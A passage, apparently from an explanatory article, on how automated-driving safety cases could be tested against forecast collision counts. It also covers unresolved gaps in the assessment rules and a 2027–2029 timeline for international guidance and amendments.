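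Authorities could ask for such a forecast without setting a maximum failure rate. The taxi manufacturer could forecast at most two collisions in heavy rain in the first year, and a third would be evidence that the safety case was wrong. This would test the whole argument, including its assumptions about traffic and pedestrian behaviour, not just the simulator's physics.

Parts of the assessment are still unsettled. In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A draft guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers simulation credibility and thresholds for reporting critical events, but adds no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum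 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group also plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029.
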